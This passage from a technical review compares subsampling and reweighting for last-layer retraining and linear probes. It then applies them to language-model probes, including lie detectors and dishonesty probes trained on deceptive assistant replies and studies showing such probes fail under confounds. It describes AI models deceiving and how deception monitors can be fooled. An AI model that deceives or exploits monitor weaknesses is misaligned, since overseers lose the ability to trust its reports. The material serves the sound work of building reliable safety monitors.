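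Hill and colleagues then set the ratio of small to large groups to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for the network's training set and the retraining set. They kept the classes equal and the amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training on the combined data only when the retraining set was more balanced than the training set. When the retraining set was less balanced, retraining lowered accuracy on the worst group. Accuracy after retraining was close to that of a network trained from the start at the retraining set's ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. The match was looser on CelebA, where one of the correlations was only 0.35.

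The result was the same on the benchmarks with their natural group sizes. Retraining on held-out data with the same mix as the training set, without class balancing in either stage, did not improve performance on any of the four datasets.

Hill and colleagues explain the free lunch on CelebA and CivilComments by the way the networks in the 2023 paper were trained. Those networks used class-balanced resampling, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse on both datasets, and they argue that retraining only repaired the damage. For Waterbirds, they note that the retraining data came from the validation set, which is more balanced. This explains the gain in the main experiments, but not the gain that LaBonte and colleagues also report on Waterbirds when they split only the training set. A few combinations of class-balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments also beat every fully trained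 network by more than one standard deviation. Balance seems to explain all but a small part of the free lunch.

Class-balanced retraining of the final layer alone let networks trained with poor class balancing match the best class-balanced ones. The collapse during long fine-tuning must therefore have happened largely in that layer, with the features still intact.

### Using a classifier's mistakes to balance groups

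Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, balance the groups indirectly. They train a network on 80% of the training set and retrain its last layer on the remaining 20%, with the weights

$$\mu_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label, $\beta_y$ is one divided by the size of class $y$, and $\gamma$ controls how much extra weight goes to examples the network got wrong. A network that relies on the background is wrong mostly about photographs whose background is unusual for their class, so those get the large weights. On Waterbirds with $\gamma=4.4$, the four groups' shares of the total weight were 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%, although the smallest group makes up about 1% of the photographs. With $\gamma=0$, the method reduces to class-balanced retraining.

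Suppose a first probe, trained on 800 of the 1,000 statements, gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 for statements that follow the negation rule and 0.1 for exceptions. Among the other 200 statements, each exception then gets $e^{0.8\gamma}$ times the weight of a statement that follows the rule. If rule-following statements outnumber exceptions 9 to 1, a $\gamma$ of about 2.7 balances the two groups, and a larger $\gamma$ gives the exceptions more total weight than the rest. The right value depends on how confident the first probe is, so Qiu and colleagues tune $\gamma$ on validation data with group labels.

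They also use an unusual penalty, $\lambda\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$, which pulls the coefficients towards the network's original last layer $\hat\theta$ instead of towards zero. The penalty stops the classifier from fitting a few heavily weighted examples at the expense of all the others. But the original layer relies on the spurious attribute, so a penalty that is too strong undoes the correction.

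High loss isn't always a good guide to which examples belong to small groups. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained on a small set of the highest-loss examples, they reached 83.0% on CelebA but only 62.7% on CivilComments, where plain class balancing reached 80.4%. Choosing examples on which the final network and an early-stopped copy disagreed gave 83.9% on CelebA and 79.1% on CivilComments, and needed as few as 20 new labels.

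### Subsampling and reweighting on identical features

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) compare subsampling and reweighting for a linear classifier most directly, in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*. They fitted logistic regressions with a tuned L1 penalty to the same frozen features, using half of each validation set. They repeated the test after flipping the recorded spurious attribute of randomly chosen examples. The last column shows their own method, which uses no group labels for training.

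| Dataset | Subsampling | Reweighting | Subsampling, 10% wrong | Reweighting, 10% wrong | Without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 95.7% | 95.2% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 86.1% | 86.1% | 83.0% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Waterbirds | 92.1% | 90.9% | 92.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| MultiNLI | 73.2% | 74.3% | 65.9% | 66.2% | 68.5% |
| CivilComments | 80.7% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 80.9% | 81.6% |

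With correct group labels, both methods averaged 85.5%. Subsampling varied more from run to run because its result depends on which examples it keeps. Averaging ten subsamples removed most of this variation. In a separate test on CelebA, averaging raised accuracy from 84.1% to 87.3% and cut the standard deviation from 3.3 points to 0.5.

Hill and colleagues got a different result on CelebA, where retraining with group subsampling consistently beat both balanced resampling and group weights. The likely reason is that they retrained using gradient descent without explicit regularization, while Stromberg and colleagues tuned the regularization penalty for each method. Neither paper tested this explanation, and the slow convergence that Hill and colleagues measured suggests that the group weights still had some effect. But the pattern matches what theory and the full-network comparisons would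 predict.

### Wrong group labels

Wrong group labels keep subsampling from fully balancing the 1,000 statements. If 10% of the negation labels are wrong, the true statements labeled as having a negation include 45 of the 50 that have one and 45 of the 450 that don't. Subsampling to 90 statements per labeled group leaves 360 statements, of which about 92 are exceptions to the negation rule. The rule is therefore right for 74% of them, instead of the 50% expected with correct labels. At an error rate of 20%, it is right for 83%.

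Reweighting has the same weakness. Stromberg and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, in a model like that of Welfert and colleagues, the two methods have the same worst-group accuracy at every error rate. This accuracy falls steadily as the error rate rises, and when half the records are wrong, it is the same as with ordinary training.

The errors did the most harm where the groups were most unequal. On MultiNLI, when 10% of the records were wrong, balancing lost nearly all its benefit over retraining without balancing, which scored 65.4%. Results on Waterbirds and CivilComments barely changed, because the groups in their retraining sets are already fairly even once the classes are balanced.

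Their remedy is to ignore the recorded groups. They fit a classifier with a very strong L1 penalty, so it can use only a few features, and treat every example it misclassifies as an exception. Then they fit a second classifier in which those examples count $c$ times as much. This is group upweighting with guessed groups, much like Just Train Twice but with two linear fits instead of two networks. On CelebA it scores less than three points lower than with correct group labels, and it does slightly better than either balancing method at an error rate of 10%.

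Switching to an L2 penalty in the first step lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments. The method needs some correct group labels to tune $c$ and the penalties. Like Just Train Twice, it doesn't protect against wrong class labels.

All this matters less for a probe when a program can record the attribute. For example, a search for negation using "not" and "never" makes few mistakes. Attributes that require judgement, such as whether a statement is controversial, are riskier.

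### When the features themselves are the problem

A linear classifier cannot recover information that the features have lost. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks on coloured digits in which colour matched the label in 80% to 100% of the training examples. Retraining the last layer on group-balanced data gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.8% when colour matched the label in 80% of examples and 91.6% when it matched in 95%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained with no link between colour and label. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when the match was 99.5% and to 77.3% when it was 100%, though the original classifiers had scored 0% in both cases.

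Features can also keep mixing the label with the attribute. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied deep feature reweighting to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign cases showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin and none of the malignant ones did, so the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group.

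| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report an improvement from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group. After retraining, lesions with a patch were easier to classify in both classes. Perhaps the pasted patches looked different from the real ones, and the model used that difference to identify malignant cases.

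The L1 penalty had set 96% of the coefficients to zero. Le and colleagues found that some of the remaining features responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Their evidence consists of heat maps for selected images, and they warn against generalizing from this dataset. A linear classifier can still use a mixed feature by subtracting another feature that responds only to the patch. But an L1 penalty increases with each extra feature the classifier uses, so it may discourage this subtraction.

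### From tuned features to language-model activations

Almost all the high scores in this section come from networks that had trained on the task. When Kirichenko and colleagues used features from a network trained only on ImageNet, deep feature reweighting scored 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% using features from networks trained on the task. The ImageNet-only results are the closer comparison for a probe on a language model, and they show that a few hundred balanced examples can be enough for one task but clearly too few for another.

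Findings that depend only on the linear classifier and its training set should carry over to probes on language models. A probe's performance on small groups will depend on the balance of its own training set, and wrong group labels will weaken both subsampling and reweighting. Averaging over several subsamples should make a probe more stable. The claim that retraining doesn't help when the group mix is unchanged is less directly relevant, because it compares a retrained final layer with the original, and a language model has no original final layer for the probe's task.

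The case for an L1 penalty is weaker. An L1 penalty drops individual features, which suits a network that represents bird and background in separate features. If a language model spreads truth and negation over many activations, dropping some of them may not separate the two. LaBonte and colleagues found L1 and L2 penalties about equally good even on tuned features, though they trained by gradient descent, which rarely sets weights to exactly zero. Retraining the final layer takes little compute, so it is practical to try both penalties.

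Methods that look for exceptions among a classifier's mistakes are the least certain to transfer. They need a first classifier whose mistakes come mainly from the spurious attribute. This is often true of a network tuned on unbalanced data, but a first probe may also misclassify statements whose truth the model doesn't represent clearly, and upweighting those would mostly add noise.

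## Experiments with probes on language-model activations

Only a few experiments test balancing on probes of language models, and most vary the number of examples in each class, so they provide little evidence about labels linked to a spurious attribute. Arithmetic can fill some of this gap, as can studies that changed which combinations of label and attribute the training set contained.

### Training with a handful of positive examples

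Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, study how to detect rare misbehaviour when examples of normal behaviour are plentiful. They train probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's beliefs and then pressures it to say something else. They use between 1 and 150 positive training examples, with either an equal number of negatives or all the available ones (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

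They measured AUC and recall. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Recall is the share of positives a probe detects when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives. The table shows how much these changed when the probes were trained on all the negatives.

| Test set | Positive examples | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
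| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives clearly help when there are ten or fewer positives, but hardly change AUC when there are 50 or more. They slightly lowered recall on the text messages, which are a harder test because the probes had trained only on emails.

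For linear probes, this is in effect a comparison between reweighting and subsampling classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained these probes with scikit-learn's "balanced" class weights, so 1,750 negatives had the same total weight as five positives. They found that weighting the loss worked better than weighted sampling. However, the averages in the table cover the five probes with the highest AUC, which are of mixed types. One type compares an activation with the average positive and the average negative example, which balances the classes without weights.

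With five positives and 1,750 negatives, the effective sample size is 19.9, about twice the ten examples that subsampling keeps. With 100 positives it is 378, still nearly twice the 200 that subsampling keeps. The ratio barely changes, so the gain in AUC probably disappears because doubling the data matters less once a probe has enough.

Penalty strength could be an alternative explanation for the gain. The linear probes all used $C=1$, and at a fixed $C$ a smaller training set means a stronger penalty. In the spam task, the subsampled probe's penalty was about 175 times stronger than the weighted probe's with five positives, and nine times stronger with 100. The difference in penalty therefore shrinks over the same range as the gain.

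Another experiment tuned $C$ between 0.001 and 10,000, but the paper plots the results and does not report how much of the gain remained. The tuning also used a separate pool of labelled examples, half of them positive, which someone with only five positives would not have.

It is hard to guess which penalty was closer to the best, because the effect of $C$ depends on the scale of the activations. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports average toxicity scores of about 103 for a probe on Gemma-2-2B and 0.4 for one on Llama-3.2-1B, and attributes such differences to scale. The same $C$ can therefore penalize one model's probe strongly and another's negligibly.

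Neither AUC nor recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends on the probe's decision threshold. Much of the harm from unequal classes comes from a misplaced threshold, so these results are weak evidence of how well a probe gives yes-or-no answers at its default threshold.

### Why too many synthetic positives hurt

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam, starting from one to ten real emails. It wrote five at a time, and a script rejected batches that contained duplicates. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives in this way worked best, raising AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Tripling was best on average across all 13 probe designs.

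Performance got worse when generated emails raised the number of positives to 10 and 20 times the original, especially with very few real emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes overfit to the style of the generated text, and they found some very similar emails when they read them. At 20 times the original number, GPT-4o mini wrote 95 of every 100 positives and none of the negatives. The procedure itself therefore makes the generated style a spurious attribute. Having the same model write some ordinary emails as negatives should weaken the link between style and label, but the paper does not test this.

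The damage was greatest for probes that compare averages. Linear probes on raw activations improved moderately and then levelled off. Probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a small number of active features, kept improving even at 20 times.

### Scarcity and imbalance on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 datasets, for tasks ranging from detecting spam to judging grammar, using between 2 and 1,024 examples. In a separate test, they varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Adding probes based on sparse autoencoders to a set of standard methods did not improve results at any number of examples or share of positives. Logistic regression was often best when data were plentiful and balanced.

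Because this comparison is between types of probe, it doesn't show whether weighting or subsampling would have helped. The test sets also had the same class ratio as the training sets, so probes trained on unbalanced data weren't tested on different class frequencies.

Kantamneni and colleagues' method for choosing penalties is useful for small sets. With 4 to 12 examples, they held out two at a time. With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation, which tests on each sixth of the data once. With more than 128, they set aside a fifth.

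Several of their datasets contained spurious attributes that nobody had recorded. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, the machine-written ones more often ended with a period and the human ones with a space. A single autoencoder feature that responds mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. The researchers also found this problem with an ordinary probe. When they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation. In three news datasets, a feature that seemed to track text length separated the topics with an AUC of about 0.99.

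Looking at a probe's top-scoring tokens is thus an easy way to find which attributes need balancing. But a spurious attribute is not always the main reason a probe fails on new data. When Kantamneni and colleagues removed suspicious features from three sparse-autoencoder probes, AUC on shifted test data rose by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and did not improve on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

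### A rare class and a rare combination

The rare examples in the spam experiment make up a whole class, while those in the 1,000 statements about truth and negation are particular combinations of a label and an attribute. The plentiful examples can therefore serve different purposes in the two cases.

Extra negatives give a spam probe more examples of ordinary emails, and a new threshold can correct most of the resulting shift in its boundary. Extra statements that follow the negation rule strengthen the correlation between negation and falsehood, which turns the probe's direction the wrong way. Tyagi and Heimersheim's advice to keep all the negatives therefore doesn't apply to a rare combination unless the weights cancel this correlation. Equal class sizes don't prevent a probe from learning such correlations either. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept probes trained on equal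 numbers of positives and negatives often classify accurately while relying heavily on spurious correlations.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison for a rare combination. It fits linear probes to ten group-balanced subsamples, as in deep feature reweighting, and with the weights of automatic feature reweighting, which depend on a first classifier's mistakes. It mainly tests how to preprocess the features, so it is not designed to decide between the two ways of balancing. Until someone compares them on language models with the penalty tuned for each method, the last-layer experiments on image and text networks remain the best guide.

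### When a combination is missing entirely

Suppose the training set contains only true statements without negation and false statements with negation. Each class then consists of a single group, so group weights are equivalent to class weights. Subsampling doesn't help because truth and negation remain perfectly correlated in every subset. Both predict every training label correctly, and the training set doesn't indicate which one the researcher meant.

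A probe with a very strong penalty then tracks whichever property, truth or negation, shifts the activations more. Suppose truth shifts them by a distance $a$ and negation by a distance $b$, in unrelated directions. The probe points along the difference between the class averages, which is the sum of both shifts. When a new statement breaks the link between the two properties, truth adds $a^2/2$ to its score and negation subtracts $b^2/2$.

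In 2026, researchers tested which of two perfectly confounded features a probe follows, using hundreds of pairs of text features in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. For instance, they might train a probe on Spanish code and English prose, then apply it to English code and Spanish prose. The size of each feature's shift predicted well which one the probe followed. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, which suggests that safety probes may follow the wrong feature when their training data contain a perfect confound. Adding an instruction that named the intended feature barely changed what the probes learned.

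If only one of the four groups is missing, the other three contain more information. For example, if there are no true statements with a negation, the false statements still show how negation shifts the activations, and a linear probe can rely on the shift being the same for true ones. Such assumptions can fail, and no weighting of the other three groups can test them. Laubrock's probes, for example, were trained on statements without negation and ranked negated statements backwards.

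The remedy is to add the missing combination, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They used a probe trained on true and false statements that appear as a chat assistant's replies to a request for a fact. In those data, the true reply is also the one that follows the instruction. The researchers added yes-or-no questions with a system prompt that demands the wrong answer, so that the true reply breaks the instruction and the false one follows it.

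Two tests show the effect. In the compliance test, the correct answer always violates a formatting rule. In the persona test, the model is instructed to play a persona such as a flat-earther, and the probe has to rank true replies above the persona's false ones. The table gives AUC.

| Language model | Compliance, before | Compliance, after | Persona, before | Persona, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
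| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.105 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.035 | 0.988 | 0.668 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.044 | 1.000 | 0.215 | 0.988 |

An AUC near zero means the original probe ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. The new probe was also trained on another topic, chemical symbols, but a version trained without it did equally well on Llama. The added questions made up only a third of the training data, so compliance still matched truth in the other two thirds. This fits the last-layer finding that the first few exceptions help the most.

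The compliance result is less impressive than it looks, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the new data to break that link. The persona test is better evidence because it resembles the training data much less. It also shows how hard it is to find every confound. On Gemma 4, a probe from earlier work scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but 0.171 on the persona test.

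A larger dataset doesn't make up for the missing combination. The earlier probe with the most training data, nearly 130,000 responses, scored 0.032 on the compliance test with Llama, 0.989 with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4. The cue a probe learns evidently varies a lot between language models, even when the training texts are the same.

### How researchers balance probe data in practice

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent example of balancing data for probes, and it relies on discarding examples. It introduces a dataset of 163,016 conversations for training lie detectors, divided into 28 families. In most families, the assistant gives an answer and then replies to a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four groups, and the label depends on the reply.

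They started from 208,145 conversations whose labels had passed a check. Within each family, they first discarded examples until message count and reply length no longer predicted the label well. Then they took equal numbers from every group, up to 8,000 conversations per family. In 17 families, the smallest group limited the sample size. The whole procedure, including the cap, kept 78% of the data, compared with the 3% to 5% that group subsampling keeps on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Subsampling discards less data when researchers can generate each group in similar numbers from the start.

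Five families lack two of the four groups. Two of these, answers to how-to questions and reports of tool results, have no separate earlier answer to balance. In each of the other three, the first answer is either always honest or always deceptive, so it can't help predict the label within that family. Across the 26 families with a separate earlier answer, the rule "the reply is as honest as the answer before it" is right for exactly half of the conversations.

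Hollinsworth and colleagues also mixed texts the language model had written under the given prompt with texts from other sources, so that a probe couldn't use a text's origin as a shortcut. Their experiments concern the amount of data and probe design, so the good results they report don't show how much the balancing contributed.

Most other recent studies balance only the classes, and do so in different ways:

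- *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) gives a weight of 3 to reasoning steps with errors, which make up 26% of its training set. Results were stable for weights from 2 to 5.
- *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) downsamples to equal classes, separately in the training and test parts.
- *PRISM* (2026) divides the weight of each scenario equally among languages, then among repeated runs, and chooses the layer to probe by balanced accuracy.

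Balanced accuracy weights both classes equally, but it can't make up for a lack of independent examples. In *PRISM*, 3,491 of 10,000 random resamples of a validation set contained only one class, almost exactly the rate expected if only one of ten independently drawn units contained the rarer class.

### Why to split before balancing

A probe trained on a small dataset can look worse than guessing if the researcher balances the whole dataset and then splits it at random into training and test sets.

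Suppose subsampling has left 50 statements in each of the four groups, so the negation rule is right for 100 of the 200. The researcher then holds out 40 at random as a test set. If the rule is right for 17 of those and wrong for 23, it is right for 83 of the training statements and wrong for 77. Because the rule is right for exactly half of all 200 statements, if it is right more than half the time in the training set, it must be right less than half the time in the test set, and vice versa. A deviation of about three statements from an even split is typical for a split of this size.

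The effect is small for negation alone, but a dataset contains many incidental attributes that each occur in only a few statements. Suppose ten statements mention Oslo, and five are true. If the training set contains all five true ones and three false ones, the test set contains the other two false ones. A probe that has learned to associate Oslo with truth gets both wrong. With thousands of activations, a probe can learn many such associations, and if it has found no real signal, its test accuracy can fall well below 50%.

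The extreme case is to hold out one statement at a time from 100 true and 100 false ones. When the held-out statement is true, 99 true and 100 false statements remain for training, so a classifier that always gives the more common training label answers "false". When the held-out statement is false, the classifier answers "true", so it is wrong every time.

The solution is to split the data into training and test sets within each group, and then balance the training set. Splitting only within classes keeps the class ratio the same in both sets, but the proportion of examples with the spurious attribute can still differ by chance. The test set needs no subsampling if the researcher reports accuracy for each group separately, since discarding test examples would make those accuracies noisier.

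Paired statements also have to be in the same part of the train-test split. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have nearly the same content but opposite labels. If one is used for training and the other for testing, a probe that has memorized the content will tend to get the test statement wrong.

### The 1,000 statements, method by method

A simple model gives a rough idea of how the methods compare on the 1,000 statements. Assume a probe with 4,096 activations, independent noise of variance 1 in each, and a very strong L2 penalty, so that the probe's direction is the weighted difference between the average true and the average false statement. Truth shifts the activations by $a=5$ and negation by $b=6$. Accuracy on new statements is then approximately

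$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a^2\pm r\,b^2}{2\sqrt{a^2+r^2b^2+4d/n_{\text{eff}}}}\right),$$

with a plus sign for the large groups and a minus sign for the small ones. Here $d$ is the number of activations and $n_{\text{eff}}$ the effective sample size. The link $r$ is the weighted share of false statements that contain a negation minus the same share for true statements. It is 0.8 in the original data and 0 when the groups are balanced.

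| Method | Link $r$ | Effective sample size | Small groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, or class balancing | 0.8 | 1,000 | 41% | over 99% |
| Upweighting small groups by 3 | 0.5 | 800 | 68% | over 99% |
| Reweighting, or upweighting by 9 | 0 | 360 | 93% | 93% |
| Upweighting by 20 | −0.38 | 206 | 97% | 71% |
| Subsampling once | 0 | 200 | 89% | 89% |
| Averaging nine subsamples | 0 | 360 | 93% | 93% |

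Balanced resampling matches reweighting if training draws enough batches. Each of the nine subsamples contains all 100 exceptions and a different ninth of the large groups. With a penalty this strong, averaging the directions of the probes trained on these subsamples gives exactly the reweighted probe.

Reweighting does better than a single subsample here because the penalty prevents the probe from fitting individual statements. Without a penalty, the subsample can do better, as in the earlier example of a probe that memorized the exceptions.

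A researcher could hardly distinguish 93% from 89% with these data. Five-fold cross-validation tests each exception once, so each small group has 50 test statements and the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy is therefore an imprecise way to choose an upweighting factor, although it should rule out values as far off as 1 or 20.

Adding new exceptions would help more than using a better method. With 50 more in each small group, a single subsample has 400 statements and reaches 94% in this model, slightly more than reweighting reaches without the additions.

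Adding the negation of every statement does not balance this set, though it would balance one that started with equal numbers of true and false statements and no negations. Each true statement without a negation produces a false one with a negation, so the groups grow to 900 and 100 and the ratio stays at 9 to 1. Adding a copy of each statement with the fact changed does balance the set. "Paris is in France" becomes "Paris is in Italy", and "Paris is not in Italy" becomes "Paris is not in France". Each change reverses the truth of a statement without adding or removing a negation, so all four groups end up with 500 statements. If the new statements are as informative as independent ones, accuracy in the model rises to about 98% in every group.
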